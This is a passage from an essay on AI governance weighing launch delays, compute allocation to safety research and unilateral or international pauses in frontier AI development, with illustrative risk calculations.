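| Waiting 60 to 90 days | About 2 months for AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |
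| Limiting capability research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 | About a year for the point at which AI rapidly accelerates its own progress |

By this estimate, Anthropic's delay gains one day for every two to three weeks. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The waiting-period figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that developers follow the rule throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted its 14-day wait only as an experiment.

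A delay gives a company a chance to improve its security before a more dangerous model exists, though two or three extra days would have almost no value in themselves. The staff the company reassigns can do safety work whether or not progress slows. The economist Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a related choice, in which a company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers an assumed 75% probability of catastrophe to 51%, and an assumed 25% to 14%, without delaying new capabilities. Under the rules Gan tested, cutting capability research as well would lower the probability by at most one more percentage point.

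These results depend on how efficiently computing power produces useful safety knowledge, which nobody has measured for systems more capable than today's. If progress requires a new idea that takes researchers years to find, extra computing power may help little.

Lifland doubts that developers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping them, and argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. American companies could slow down by that much without falling behind, but a slowdown of many years would require China's agreement.

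The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. Under this plan, if China were determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but relies on it much less. The two sides disagree mainly about how quickly safety research can lower the launch risk, and neither has strong evidence about systems that haven't been built yet.

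### Moving the deadline

In the waiting model, h is fixed, but people can change it. If an agreement cut h from 1% to 0.5%, Plan A would become the better plan even though the developer's own technology had not improved. Karnofsky recognised this in *We're not ready* (2023), where he wrote that he would have the whole world pause if the decision were his, but was less certain about a pause that only some developers joined.

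The developer's own choices can also affect h. Mowshowitz argues that when Anthropic races to superintelligence, it induces others to race too. If so, Plan B is riskier than it looks, because hurrying to get ahead of dangerous rivals makes them hurry as well. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American research. In that case, anyone who treats China's progress as independent overestimates h.

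Many people in the industry say they want coordination. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. On the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) points out that nobody has settled what "pacing" would mean in practice, which makes it easy to support and hard to implement.

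A single company could start a pause without an agreement. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause that ends if others do not join. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that h is 1% and a company that could launch after one year at a 5% risk waits another six months to see what its rivals do. If they refuse to pause, it launches, and the wait has raised the total risk from 5.95% to 6.42%. If they join, h falls to 0.1%, the company switches to Plan A, and the total risk is 4.62%. Waiting therefore reduces the expected total risk if the chance that the others will join is more than about 26%.

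The company would also have to judge whether its rivals had paused. Irving warns that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) suggests that companies should regularly report how they use their computing power and let independent auditors check the reports. A company could then prove to its rivals that it had cut its capability research.
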